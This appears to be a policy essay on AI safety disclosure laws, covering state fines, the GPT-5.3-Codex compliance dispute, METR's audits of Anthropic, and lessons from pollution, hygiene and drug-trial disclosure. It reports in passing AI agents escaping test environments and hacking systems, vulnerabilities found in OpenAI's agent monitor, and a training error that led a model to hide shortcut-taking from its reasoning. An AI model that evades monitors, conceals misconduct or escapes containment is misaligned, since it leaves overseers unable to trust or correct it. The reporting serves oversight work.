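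Comparing what companies published before and after January 2026 cannot isolate the law's effect, because too much else changed around that time. Models became more dangerous, which gave companies more to report. The EU Code appeared, researchers published reporting standards, and journalists embarrassed the companies that had published late. Companies also knew from September 2025 that the California law was coming, so some may have changed what they published before it applied, and those changes now look voluntary.

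A fairer test would also follow companies that the law doesn't cover. Suppose that covered companies gained 15 points on a transparency index between 2025 and 2027, while the others gained 12. The law could then account for only about three points of the gain, and with a dozen or so companies, even that difference might be due to chance. The 2025 index could be the baseline, because Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists only models from before the law applied. Researchers would have to keep the same indicators and score safety disclosures separately from subjects the law doesn't cover, such as training data.

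## Who checks the reports and what happens when one is wrong

The Grok 4.5 card's description "sub-threshold" seems odd given the model's virology score of 65.5%, but readers can't tell whether the description is false without SpaceXAI's internal records. Anyone who suspects an error has to persuade the company to explain it or an official to demand the records. In California and New York, that official is the attorney general, and the largest fine is very small compared with a leading developer's revenue.

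### When a wrong statement breaks the law

New York and California have the same two bans in their laws. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own safety frameworks. The bans aren't limited to the required reports, so a developer could break the law with a misleading blog post.

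Suppose the company in the earlier biology example publishes its score of 62%, below its threshold of 70%, and an outside laboratory gets 74% from the released model a month later. The gap is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove a violation, because the law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. If the company's staff had already seen 74% and left it out, it could hardly claim good faith. If they had never tried the better methods, the company might be sincere, but the attorney general could argue that no competent tester would have stopped at 62%. If the laboratory used a tool that didn't exist on release day, the company would probably be exempt.

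The laboratory couldn't sue for the penalty, because New York's law creates no private right of action and California also leaves the penalty to its attorney general. An outsider can only send in the evidence, and the attorney general decides whether to sue. Once a case begins, the attorney general can obtain test records and internal messages through ordinary litigation procedures.

New York's new AI office will see more than the public does, but the law's reporting rules don't entitle it to test records. It will receive the confidential summaries on internal use and reports of critical safety incidents, which are due within 72 hours. Officials could catch a false report by comparing it with a later incident report. For example, a company might write that its model had never tried to evade monitoring, then have to report a month later that it had been hiding such an attempt. Large developers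 must pay the office's operating costs, which should help it hire people who can understand the reports.

### How the fines compare with revenue

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois will have the same limits, according to EIN Presswire's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards*. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's August 2026 article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*.

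OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). The table shows how long a company with that revenue takes to bring in enough to cover the maximum fine.

| Regime | Maximum fine | Share of $50 billion | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million per violation | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
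| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | About 10 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million each | 0.006% | About half an hour |
| EU | 3% of global turnover | 3% | About 11 days |

New York's penalty section doesn't specify whether five false statements in a report count as one violation or five. If they count as five, the maximum penalty is $13 million, which OpenAI would earn in a little over two hours.

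Fines of this size can't deter a large company on their own. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $960 million a week. If delaying a release by a week for more tests cost it only 1% of that, it would lose $9.6 million, while a 10% chance of a $1 million fine would cost it $100,000 on average. A lawsuit could still hurt the company in other ways, such as by exposing internal messages to customers and journalists.

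New York's penalties also apply only to large developers, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers small ones too. A start-up that lied about its model's ability to help with bioweapons would break the law but wouldn't face a penalty under the law's penalty section.

The EU could fine a company with $50 billion in turnover up to about $1.5 billion. EU officials also have better means of finding errors, because the AI Act lets them require documents and evaluate a model themselves. They can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives them incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. An American company can defend a wrong statement as sincere and reasonable, but sincerity wouldn't protect a careless provider in the EU.

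### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of California's rules came five weeks after they took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks companies' safety commitments, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore the law.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project argued that the model's "High" rating triggered this requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have the safeguards in place before release.

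The critics drew some of their evidence from OpenAI's system card. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, points out that OpenAI says in the introduction that it is "activating associated safeguards" but acknowledges on page 29 that the measures may not appear to meet the framework's standard. OpenAI explained in the card that it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). It believed the model lacked that autonomy.

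OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident" it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the wording in the card. Its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the judgement on autonomy. OpenAI based that judgement on indirect tests because it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find the wording ambiguous.

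The card makes it harder to accuse OpenAI of misleading anyone, because a careful reader could find OpenAI's interpretation of its framework there. But a company can also be penalised for failing to follow its framework, and the good-faith exception covers only statements. If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI's sincere belief that it didn't might not be a defence. The law gives no rule for interpreting an ambiguous framework, and if companies can decide what theirs means when they release a model, they have a reason to write it vaguely.

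OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by amending its framework, as California allows. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" for this reason.

The California attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No action over the release appears to have become public by early December. That could mean officials found no violation, were still investigating or never looked.

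The Midas Project found another possible error by comparing scores. On 12 February Google updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When asked about these, a spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The scores make that plausible, but only Google's records could confirm or refute it.

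### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk documents since October 2025. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its finding on automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

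METR could check the August report much more thoroughly because it also read the private version. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on an assessment of Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

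The public August report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

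METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, and also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

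"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally true of 1.97, but it is also true of 1.3, and readers of the public version could not tell which was closer. This would still be a hard case for an attorney general, who would have to show that the omission was material and concerned catastrophic risk or its management. Anthropic could answer that its best estimate was below two. METR's review corrected the public record without anyone having to prove a violation, although the correction came 12 weeks after the report.

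METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times. The report disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say that the redactions mattered to its conclusions but could not overrule them, so readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

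Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious argument against publishing the details, but not against showing them to officials who can keep them secret. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

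Outside reviewers can also test whether a safeguard works. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit group, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this. A system card could have truthfully stated that OpenAI monitored its agents, and readers would not have learned about these vulnerabilities.

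### Why the reviewers still depend on the companies

METR takes no payment from the companies it examines. It is funded by donations and says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Companies do give it free use of their models. More importantly, they decide whether it gets access at all, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR has acknowledged criticising redactions could affect its future access.

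The autumn assessment had other problems of this kind. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague without the conflict to review that person's work. Such conflicts would be hard to avoid altogether, because few people have the skills and AI companies are eager to hire them.

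The terms of access improved during 2026. Anthropic had the right to veto all of METR's review of another part of the August document, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It asked for no redactions, and METR kept its conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes newer terms, which give six METR employees office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can no longer veto their findings on risk. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question, and it keeps customer data, legally privileged material and the design of its models off limits.

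Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio was in that tier in October, while it was reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, so Anthropic could have stopped it from publishing an alarming conclusion.

Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their evaluators, which can skew the findings even when the evaluators are honest. Suppose two groups are equally competent, but one calls a borderline model dangerous 60% of the time and the other 30%. A company with a borderline model halves its chance of an unwelcome finding by hiring the second group.

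*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships with companies and work under standard terms, so that a company can't shop for a lenient auditor. People moving between auditors and AI companies, in either direction, would have to wait for a set period. The paper also recommends urgently exploring other ways to pay auditors. It proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. The non-profit could withdraw accreditation from auditors who do poor work, and government would give final approval to its standards.

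Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state a level of assurance from 1 to 4. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more private information and look more broadly at the company. Only at level 4 could they rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues regard level 1 as the best of current practice and levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible. So even when a current audit is favourable, the company may have hidden an important result from its auditors. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies and would gain from more demand for audits, but that interest gives them little reason to publicise this weakness in current audits.

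### Audits required by law

From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to have outside audits. The law sets standards for auditors' expertise and bars financial conflicts of interest, according to EIN Presswire. The state's emergency management agency may also publish a list of large developers that comply. A company could worry more about being left off the list than about a fine, because business customers might ask why it was missing.

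Companies release models much more often than once a year, so an auditor who checks reports annually may be reviewing one on a model that customers no longer use. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors list the assumptions behind each conclusion and treat the conclusion as expired when any of them no longer holds. They also suggest a new review after a major release or a serious incident.

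An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. If that standard is the company's own framework, a thin framework makes the audit easy to pass. Gallagher gives the example of Anthropic, which published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy California's law just before it took effect, and kept its more detailed commitments in a voluntary policy. She expects an auditor would find Anthropic compliant with the Frontier Compliance Framework because it requires so little.

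Gallagher prefers the system used for company accounts, in which an expert non-profit writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that California was right not to prescribe standards because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. Gallagher concedes that legislators shouldn't write the technical rules, but she objects to letting the companies write them. An independent standards body would meet both concerns if it could keep up with the technology.

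California passed laws on AI auditors in September 2026. On 18 November the state released recommendations for further AI safety legislation, including safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers and ways for the state to respond to emergencies, according to Varona (2026). These recommendations don't yet bind developers.

A week earlier, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, examined how California should carry out SB 53. Following the "trust but verify" approach of the 2025 California report, it concludes that the state needs a stronger evaluation system to verify companies' claims. The state also has to settle basic questions, such as how detailed a framework must be. An official answer to that question might have prevented or shortened the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex.

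This field is small. By the time the study was published, one of its writers had moved to the California office that receives companies' confidential summaries, another to Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on the study, to OpenAI.

### Employees who know that a report is wrong

In the biology example, the employee who ran the better test would know, before any outsider could suspect it, that the company had left out the 74%. California forbids frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports.

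This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The employee who ran the biology test would probably qualify. A contractor who graded the answers probably wouldn't, and an engineer on another team who saw the higher score might not either. California's general whistleblower law gives the engineer some protection for reporting suspected lawbreaking to the government. New York's frontier AI law has no section on whistleblowers.

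An employee may also have nothing unlawful to report, since an accurate summary that is too short to reveal a problem probably complies.

Some insiders leave instead. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when needed. Robinson's complaint about culture doesn't allege that a particular report was false, so it gives an attorney general little to act on. But he was unusually well placed to compare the reports with the evidence behind them.

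### Investors and European officials

Even where the public can't sue, American securities law lets people who bought shares recover losses caused by materially false or misleading statements. A company selling shares to the public is liable for such statements in its registration documents even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone. If a company sold $20 billion of shares and the price fell by 10% when an omitted safety finding became public, investors could claim up to $2 billion, which is 2,000 times California's maximum fine for one violation.

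On 10 November 2026, while preparing to list its shares, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. If that statement were materially misleading, investors who lost money could sue Anthropic without waiting for an attorney general to act. But securities law protects investors only against financial loss, so they would have little to sue over if a false safety claim endangered the public without moving the share price.

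The European Commission may use its new powers before any American state does. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report of 4 December 2026. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had already asked them how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts such testing as research. If they are right, the Commission could fine a company for a misleading report about a model on the market but might have no power over the tests in which the most serious incidents occurred.

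## Whether published reports change what companies do

Attorneys general and the European Commission can put pressure on a company, but supporters of disclosure laws expect much of the pressure to come from other readers, who can buy a different product, criticise a weak test or sell their shares. Governments have relied on the same idea for decades to deal with pollution, dirty restaurants and unpublished drug trials, so researchers have had time to measure the results.

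### How disclosure is supposed to work

In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) compared 18 disclosure policies, 15 of them American. They describe a cycle that starts when a company must publish information. A reader notices it, understands it and makes a different choice. The company then notices that choice, works out the reason for it and changes its conduct. The policy succeeds only if that change serves the purpose of the law. If each of the six steps taken by the reader and the company independently had an 80% chance of happening, all six would happen only about 26% of the time.

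Readers tend to use information when it reaches them while they are making a choice it bears on. They also have to understand it. American employers must give workers data sheets on dangerous chemicals, but Fung and colleagues cite a study in which workers understood only about 60% of the contents. Those who did understand the sheets could rarely change jobs or persuade a manager to use a different chemical.

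Companies can misread their customers too. The maker of a sugary cereal may blame falling sales on a rival's advertising when shoppers are put off by the sugar content on the label. A car maker that understands its customers correctly may still need three or four years to redesign the car.

Specialists can help interpret reports, as environmental groups do when they rank polluters, though they may have aims of their own. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) advises governments to look for an alternative to disclosure when experts don't agree on how to measure the problem, when a risk is hard to communicate or when the responsible agency can't oversee the system. Frontier AI has at least the first two problems.

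### The argument that disclosure laws usually fail

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) reach a much harsher verdict, that disclosure laws chronically fail to achieve their purpose. They found several hundred such laws in California, Michigan and Illinois alone, and reviewed the research on whether such laws worked. For a disclosure to work, legislators have to choose the right information, companies have to assemble it and present it fairly, and ordinary people have to find, understand and use it. Each disclosure also competes with all the others for people's time. Ryan Bubb, a law professor who reviewed the pair's later book, summarises this last point as "overgrazing".

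Two of their objections apply even when the readers are experts. A disclosure law can let legislators feel they have dealt with a problem, and so never attempt a harder rule. A correct but empty disclosure can also protect the company that makes it. For example, courts may be slower to strike out an unfair contract term if the customer received proper notice.

Charles Howland, a lawyer at the US Environmental Protection Agency writing in a personal capacity, accepts much of this for mortgages and software licences but not for pollution. In The Regulatory Review's *Are Mandated Environmental, Health and Safety Risk Disclosures Really as Bad* (2015), he argues that environmental disclosures fill gaps in ordinary regulation without replacing it. He adds that people who can't interpret the figures can ask someone who can, and that many companies had never gathered the information until the law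 required it.

The economist Ginger Zhe Jin argued in The Regulatory Review that minimum standards also have drawbacks, such as keeping new companies out of a market, and that it would be more useful to ask what makes disclosure effective. Ben-Shahar and Schneider were not persuaded, and in their final reply, summarized in The Regulatory Review's *Is Mandatory Disclosure Helping Consumers?* (2015), they urged supporters of disclosure to look for rules that address the underlying problems directly.

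The complaint that nobody reads disclosures applies less to AI safety reports than to mortgage forms, because a few skilled readers can read the reports on everyone else's behalf. But Howland's defence depends on there being ordinary regulation for disclosure to supplement. American states set no safety standard for frontier models to meet, so the charge that disclosure lets legislators avoid hard choices is stronger here than it was for pollution.

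Supporters reply that the choices come later. Bommasani and colleagues recommended laws that generate evidence partly because the science of testing AI was still immature. In their Carnegie study, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues likewise call SB 53 a first step that should inform later policy. This reply answers the objection only if legislators act on the evidence.

### Pollution and restaurant hygiene

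The US Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, requires factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release. Reported releases of the originally listed chemicals fell by almost half between 1988 and the end of the 1990s.

House buyers had little to do with this, since they seldom saw the figures while choosing a home. Investors reacted on the day the first figures came out. *Pollution as News* (1995), by James Hamilton, compared companies' share prices that day with the prices expected from wider market movements, and found that the companies lost an average of $4.1 million each in market value. Some chief executives, who had to sign off on the reports, said the requirement made them focus on their company's total pollution for the first time. Some chemical companies cut their releases before the press or public had responded.

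The size of the improvement is uncertain. Nobody had collected these figures nationally before 1987, so researchers can't tell whether releases were already falling, and other pollution rules tightened during the same years. Fung and colleagues also cite research on "paper reductions", in which a company responds to the inventory by changing its definitions or estimation method without reducing its pollution. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared companies' figures with air monitor readings and found that the readings did not always show the large drops companies had reported.

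Restaurant hygiene grades looked like a clearer success. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a grade of A, B or C to display at the entrance. Five years later, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that inspection scores had risen by about 5%, that an A grade increased a restaurant's revenue by about 5%, and that hospital admissions for food poisoning had fallen by 20%. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider made an exception for these grades, and nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted similar systems.

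The figure for hospital admissions came from comparing Los Angeles with the rest of California before and after the change. Jin and Leslie also used digestive illnesses unrelated to food as a second comparison. If, for example, admissions had fallen by 30% in Los Angeles and 10% elsewhere, the estimated effect of the grades would be a drop of roughly 20 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if admissions in Los Angeles would otherwise have followed the same path as in the rest of the state.

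Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles would have fallen even without restaurant grades. They extended the hospital records from five years to 26, which showed that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California and that admissions in Los Angeles had peaked in 1994, well before the grades were introduced. They then applied the original study's method to other Southern Californian counties, which had not changed their grading, and found almost the same "effect" there.

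In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) still found a marked decline in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, but the difference from the rest of Southern California was not statistically significant. They suggest that the grades may also have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties. That is possible, but the outbreak explains the same pattern without any such effect. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and customers. Diners and restaurants probably did respond to the grades, but it is doubtful that this kept many people out of hospital.

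*Digitizing Disclosure*, a study of San Francisco restaurants on the review site Yelp, suggests that how hygiene scores are presented matters. It found that posting scores there reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. Adding a prominent alert for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert became less likely to receive another. But the value of a grade depends on the quality of the inspection. The Transparency Policy Project cites research by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York.

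### Drug trials and forced labour

In two other fields the chain often broke at the start, because organisations did not publish what the law required or published very little.

A 2007 US law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on a government website, normally within a year of finishing the trial. *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) examined 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results for 41% of them on time and 64% overall. The law allowed fines of about $10,000 a day, but regulators had not imposed any. Drug companies complied more often than universities and other non-commercial sponsors, which is mildly encouraging for a law aimed at large AI companies.

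Reporting rules may change behavior by making people commit in advance to how they will judge their results. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large government-funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main measure, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that measure beforehand. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may not explain the whole drop. But registration can work even if no patient reads the register, because it prevents researchers from choosing the most flattering measure after seeing the data. An AI developer that published its thresholds before testing a model would face the same constraint.

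Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires companies with a turnover of at least £36 million to publish a yearly statement on what they have done to keep forced labour out of their business and supply chains. A company may comply by stating that it has done nothing, and the law set no fines for failing to publish. An official review by Frank Field, Maria Miller and Elizabeth Butler-Sloss estimated in 2019 that about 40% of the companies covered were not complying at all, and it criticised others for treating the statement as a formality. The estimate covers only compliance with the reporting requirement, so it can't show whether forced labour fell.

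California's AI law also lets a company report that it did very little, for instance that no outside evaluator took part. Failure to publish is a smaller danger than under the British law, which covers thousands of companies, many of them obscure. Journalists notice within days when a leading AI developer releases a model without a report.

### Who uses AI safety reports

Different readers can do different things with an AI safety report, and the process that leads from publication to a change in what the company does tends to fail at a different step for each.

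| Reader | Choice a report could change | Likeliest break in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Legislators and regulators | Whether to write new rules or open an investigation | Too few staff who can spot a weak test |
| Business customers | Which model to buy | No common scale for comparing models |
| Researchers | What to test or criticise | No access to the evidence behind a summary |
| Journalists | What to publicise | Attention moves on before the company changes anything |
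| Investors | Which shares to hold | A safety finding may have little effect on profits |
| Rival developers | Their own tests and safeguards | Companies keep the useful details secret |

The most complete example comes from legislators. Senator Wiener drew on the companies' own reports of growing weapons risks to argue for SB 53. However, he had sponsored a stricter bill a year earlier, so the reports supported a view he already held. They may have influenced undecided colleagues more, but nobody has shown that they changed a vote.

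There appears to be no recorded case of a business customer choosing a different model because of a safety report. A buyer can compare prices and speed at a glance, but not safety findings. The nearest equivalent to the Yelp alert would be a short warning on the page where software developers select a model. Someone would first have to decide what warrants a warning, and experts have not agreed on a measure.

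Researchers have made the most use of the reports. Their criticism in 2025 probably explains some of the detail in OpenAI's later system cards. This is the best example of readers changing a company's behaviour, but the change was in its reporting. The clearest corrections to safeguards came from people with access to the systems, such as the outside testers of ChatGPT Agent and of OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found faults that a public reader could not have found in a system card.

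Journalists covered late and missing reports in 2025 before xAI and Google published theirs, and the coverage probably led both companies to publish sooner. Campaigners and reporters also used OpenAI's own system card in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, but no enforcement action has become public.

Even testing whether investors react is difficult. Hamilton could study the pollution figures because they came out separately from other company news. AI companies usually publish a system card on the day they launch the product, so a rise in the share price could reflect excitement about the model and hide any alarm about its risks. A company's size also weakens any reaction. Georgiev (2026), in *Disclosure as a Corporate Governance Tool*, points out that under American securities law, whether a fact is material depends on the size of the company, so the largest companies can lawfully omit matters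 that are serious in absolute terms. An incident that costs $20 million might be decisive for a start-up's investors and trivial for Google's.

Rival developers have a stronger reason to read the reports closely, because their own models may have the same faults. A security incident at OpenAI did prompt Anthropic to search its old records for similar failures, but a pre-release report did not prompt that search.

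Google gave its rivals something similar to check in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026. During one training run, Google had accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cited this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

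After reading Google's account, another developer could check its own training for the same error, and a regulator could ask whether a drop in admitted misconduct reflects better behaviour or better concealment. Anthropic had also exposed its models' reasoning to grading, so the question applies to at least two companies. No developer is known to have changed its training because of the account, which is less than two months old.

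Outside readers do not seem to have changed a release decision either. Bengio and colleagues describe companies that added biological safeguards in 2025, but those companies acted on their own test results before any outsider could read about them. OpenAI did the same when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. A report published on release day can influence only the next release or a later change to the same model.

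### What reporting costs

There appears to be no public estimate of what a transparency report alone costs. Reporting the seven basic facts costs almost nothing, and the four summaries add little for a company that has already done the tests. Producing serious evidence costs more. If 20 specialists, each costing $500,000 a year, spent six months on the tests and the report, the total would be $5 million. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than an hour, but for a company just above the $500 million threshold, it would be about 1% of annual revenue.

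This supports Ben-Shahar and Schneider's complaint that disclosure favours large companies, since much of the expense is no lower for a small business. Legislators can address this by exempting small companies from some or all of the requirements. New York City applied its calorie-labelling rule only to chains with at least 15 restaurants, and the state AI laws require only the basic facts from smaller developers.

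Companies may be limited more by skilled staff than by money, because the people best able to explain a biology test are often the ones who would otherwise be improving it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a modest medical research programme that spent 17% of its budget dealing with its ethics board. AI companies could similarly lose experts' time if states began to demand the same information in different formats, and the public would learn nothing more. The close match between the three state laws has so far limited this problem.

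Companies also see it as a loss when competitors learn from their reports. Georgiev argues that lawmakers should mostly ignore this loss, because it is another company's gain and society as a whole loses little. The argument works for many trade secrets, but it is weaker for a method that would help every laboratory build dangerous abilities faster, since a rival's gain could then add to the public's risk. A company that withholds a detail for this reason ought to explain why publishing it would increase danger and not just competition.

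Lawyers can also fill a report with boilerplate, standard wording that would suit any company. "Our models may present risks that we have not identified" is true of every model, so it doesn't help readers. Rules about length are unlikely to prevent this. Georgiev reports that after American regulators changed their rules on risk disclosures in 2020, partly to make company filings shorter, 79% of companies wrote more pages on risk. He thinks boilerplate is a more serious problem than the amount of information, because investors benefit when a few experts read closely.

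Readers increasingly use AI to get through long documents, so a 186-page report is less of an obstacle. But Georgiev also cites evidence that companies now write with software in mind, for example by avoiding words that trading programs treat as negative. An AI developer would know how to do this better than most companies.

The benefits of a report are harder to estimate than its costs. If the $5 million report had one chance in 10,000 of preventing a $100 billion disaster, its expected benefit would be $10 million, twice its cost. If the chance were one in a million, the benefit would be only $100,000. Nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth, whereas the company can document what it spent. Georgiev warns that this imbalance makes regulators too ready to cut disclosure rules. But this imbalance does not show that any particular requirement is worth having, and a requirement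 that produces only boilerplate has no large hidden benefit.

### The incentive not to look

Mandatory reporting may tempt companies not to look for dangers, since they can't disclose what they haven't found. In California, it may also tempt them to leave risks out of their frameworks, since they may then have nothing to report on those risks. Georgiev describes a similar temptation in American accounting. Companies must publish separate figures for lines of business that their top decision-maker oversees, so some may keep the chief executive from supervising a line of business to avoid publishing its results.

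The incentive to skip a test can be large. Suppose a test has a 20% chance of producing an alarming result that would delay a release by four weeks, and each week's delay costs $9.6 million, as in the earlier example about fines. Running the test then costs the company $7.7 million on average, not counting staff. Most of this cost would remain without a disclosure law, because an alarming result is a reason to delay whether or not anyone publishes it. Publication adds embarrassment and some legal risk. Repealing the reporting rules would therefore leave most of the incentive in place, while requiring companies to run specified tests would address it directly.

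Partial reporting can distort priorities even when a company does test. Weil and colleagues describe how hospitals that have to publish some measures of patient safety may neglect dangers they don't have to report, or turn away the sickest patients to protect their figures. AI companies might similarly concentrate on the catastrophic risks in the legal definition and give less attention to manipulation or harm to vulnerable users. No AI company is known to have dropped a test to avoid reporting the result, but outsiders would struggle to detect this.

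Penalties can also discourage disclosure, as Google's training error showed. The penalty applied to shortcuts that the model's output disclosed, so the output disclosed fewer. Companies respond to incentives in more complicated ways, but if every frank disclosure brings bad headlines and every vague one goes unnoticed, their lawyers will recommend vagueness. The state laws get the legal incentives roughly right, since they penalise misleading statements and failures to report but not bad results. Critics could help by treating a company that omits a test at least as harshly as one that publishes a poor score.

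### Discipline inside the company

Writing a report may improve a company's conduct even if hardly anyone reads it. The best evidence comes from finance. In *The Hidden Work of Securities Disclosures*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Timothy Lytton and Anne Tucker describe interviews with 20 people who help produce or oversee mutual funds' legal disclosures. The interviewees agreed that few ordinary investors read the disclosures, but said the documents mattered because staff had to keep the fund's investments in line with its published strategy.

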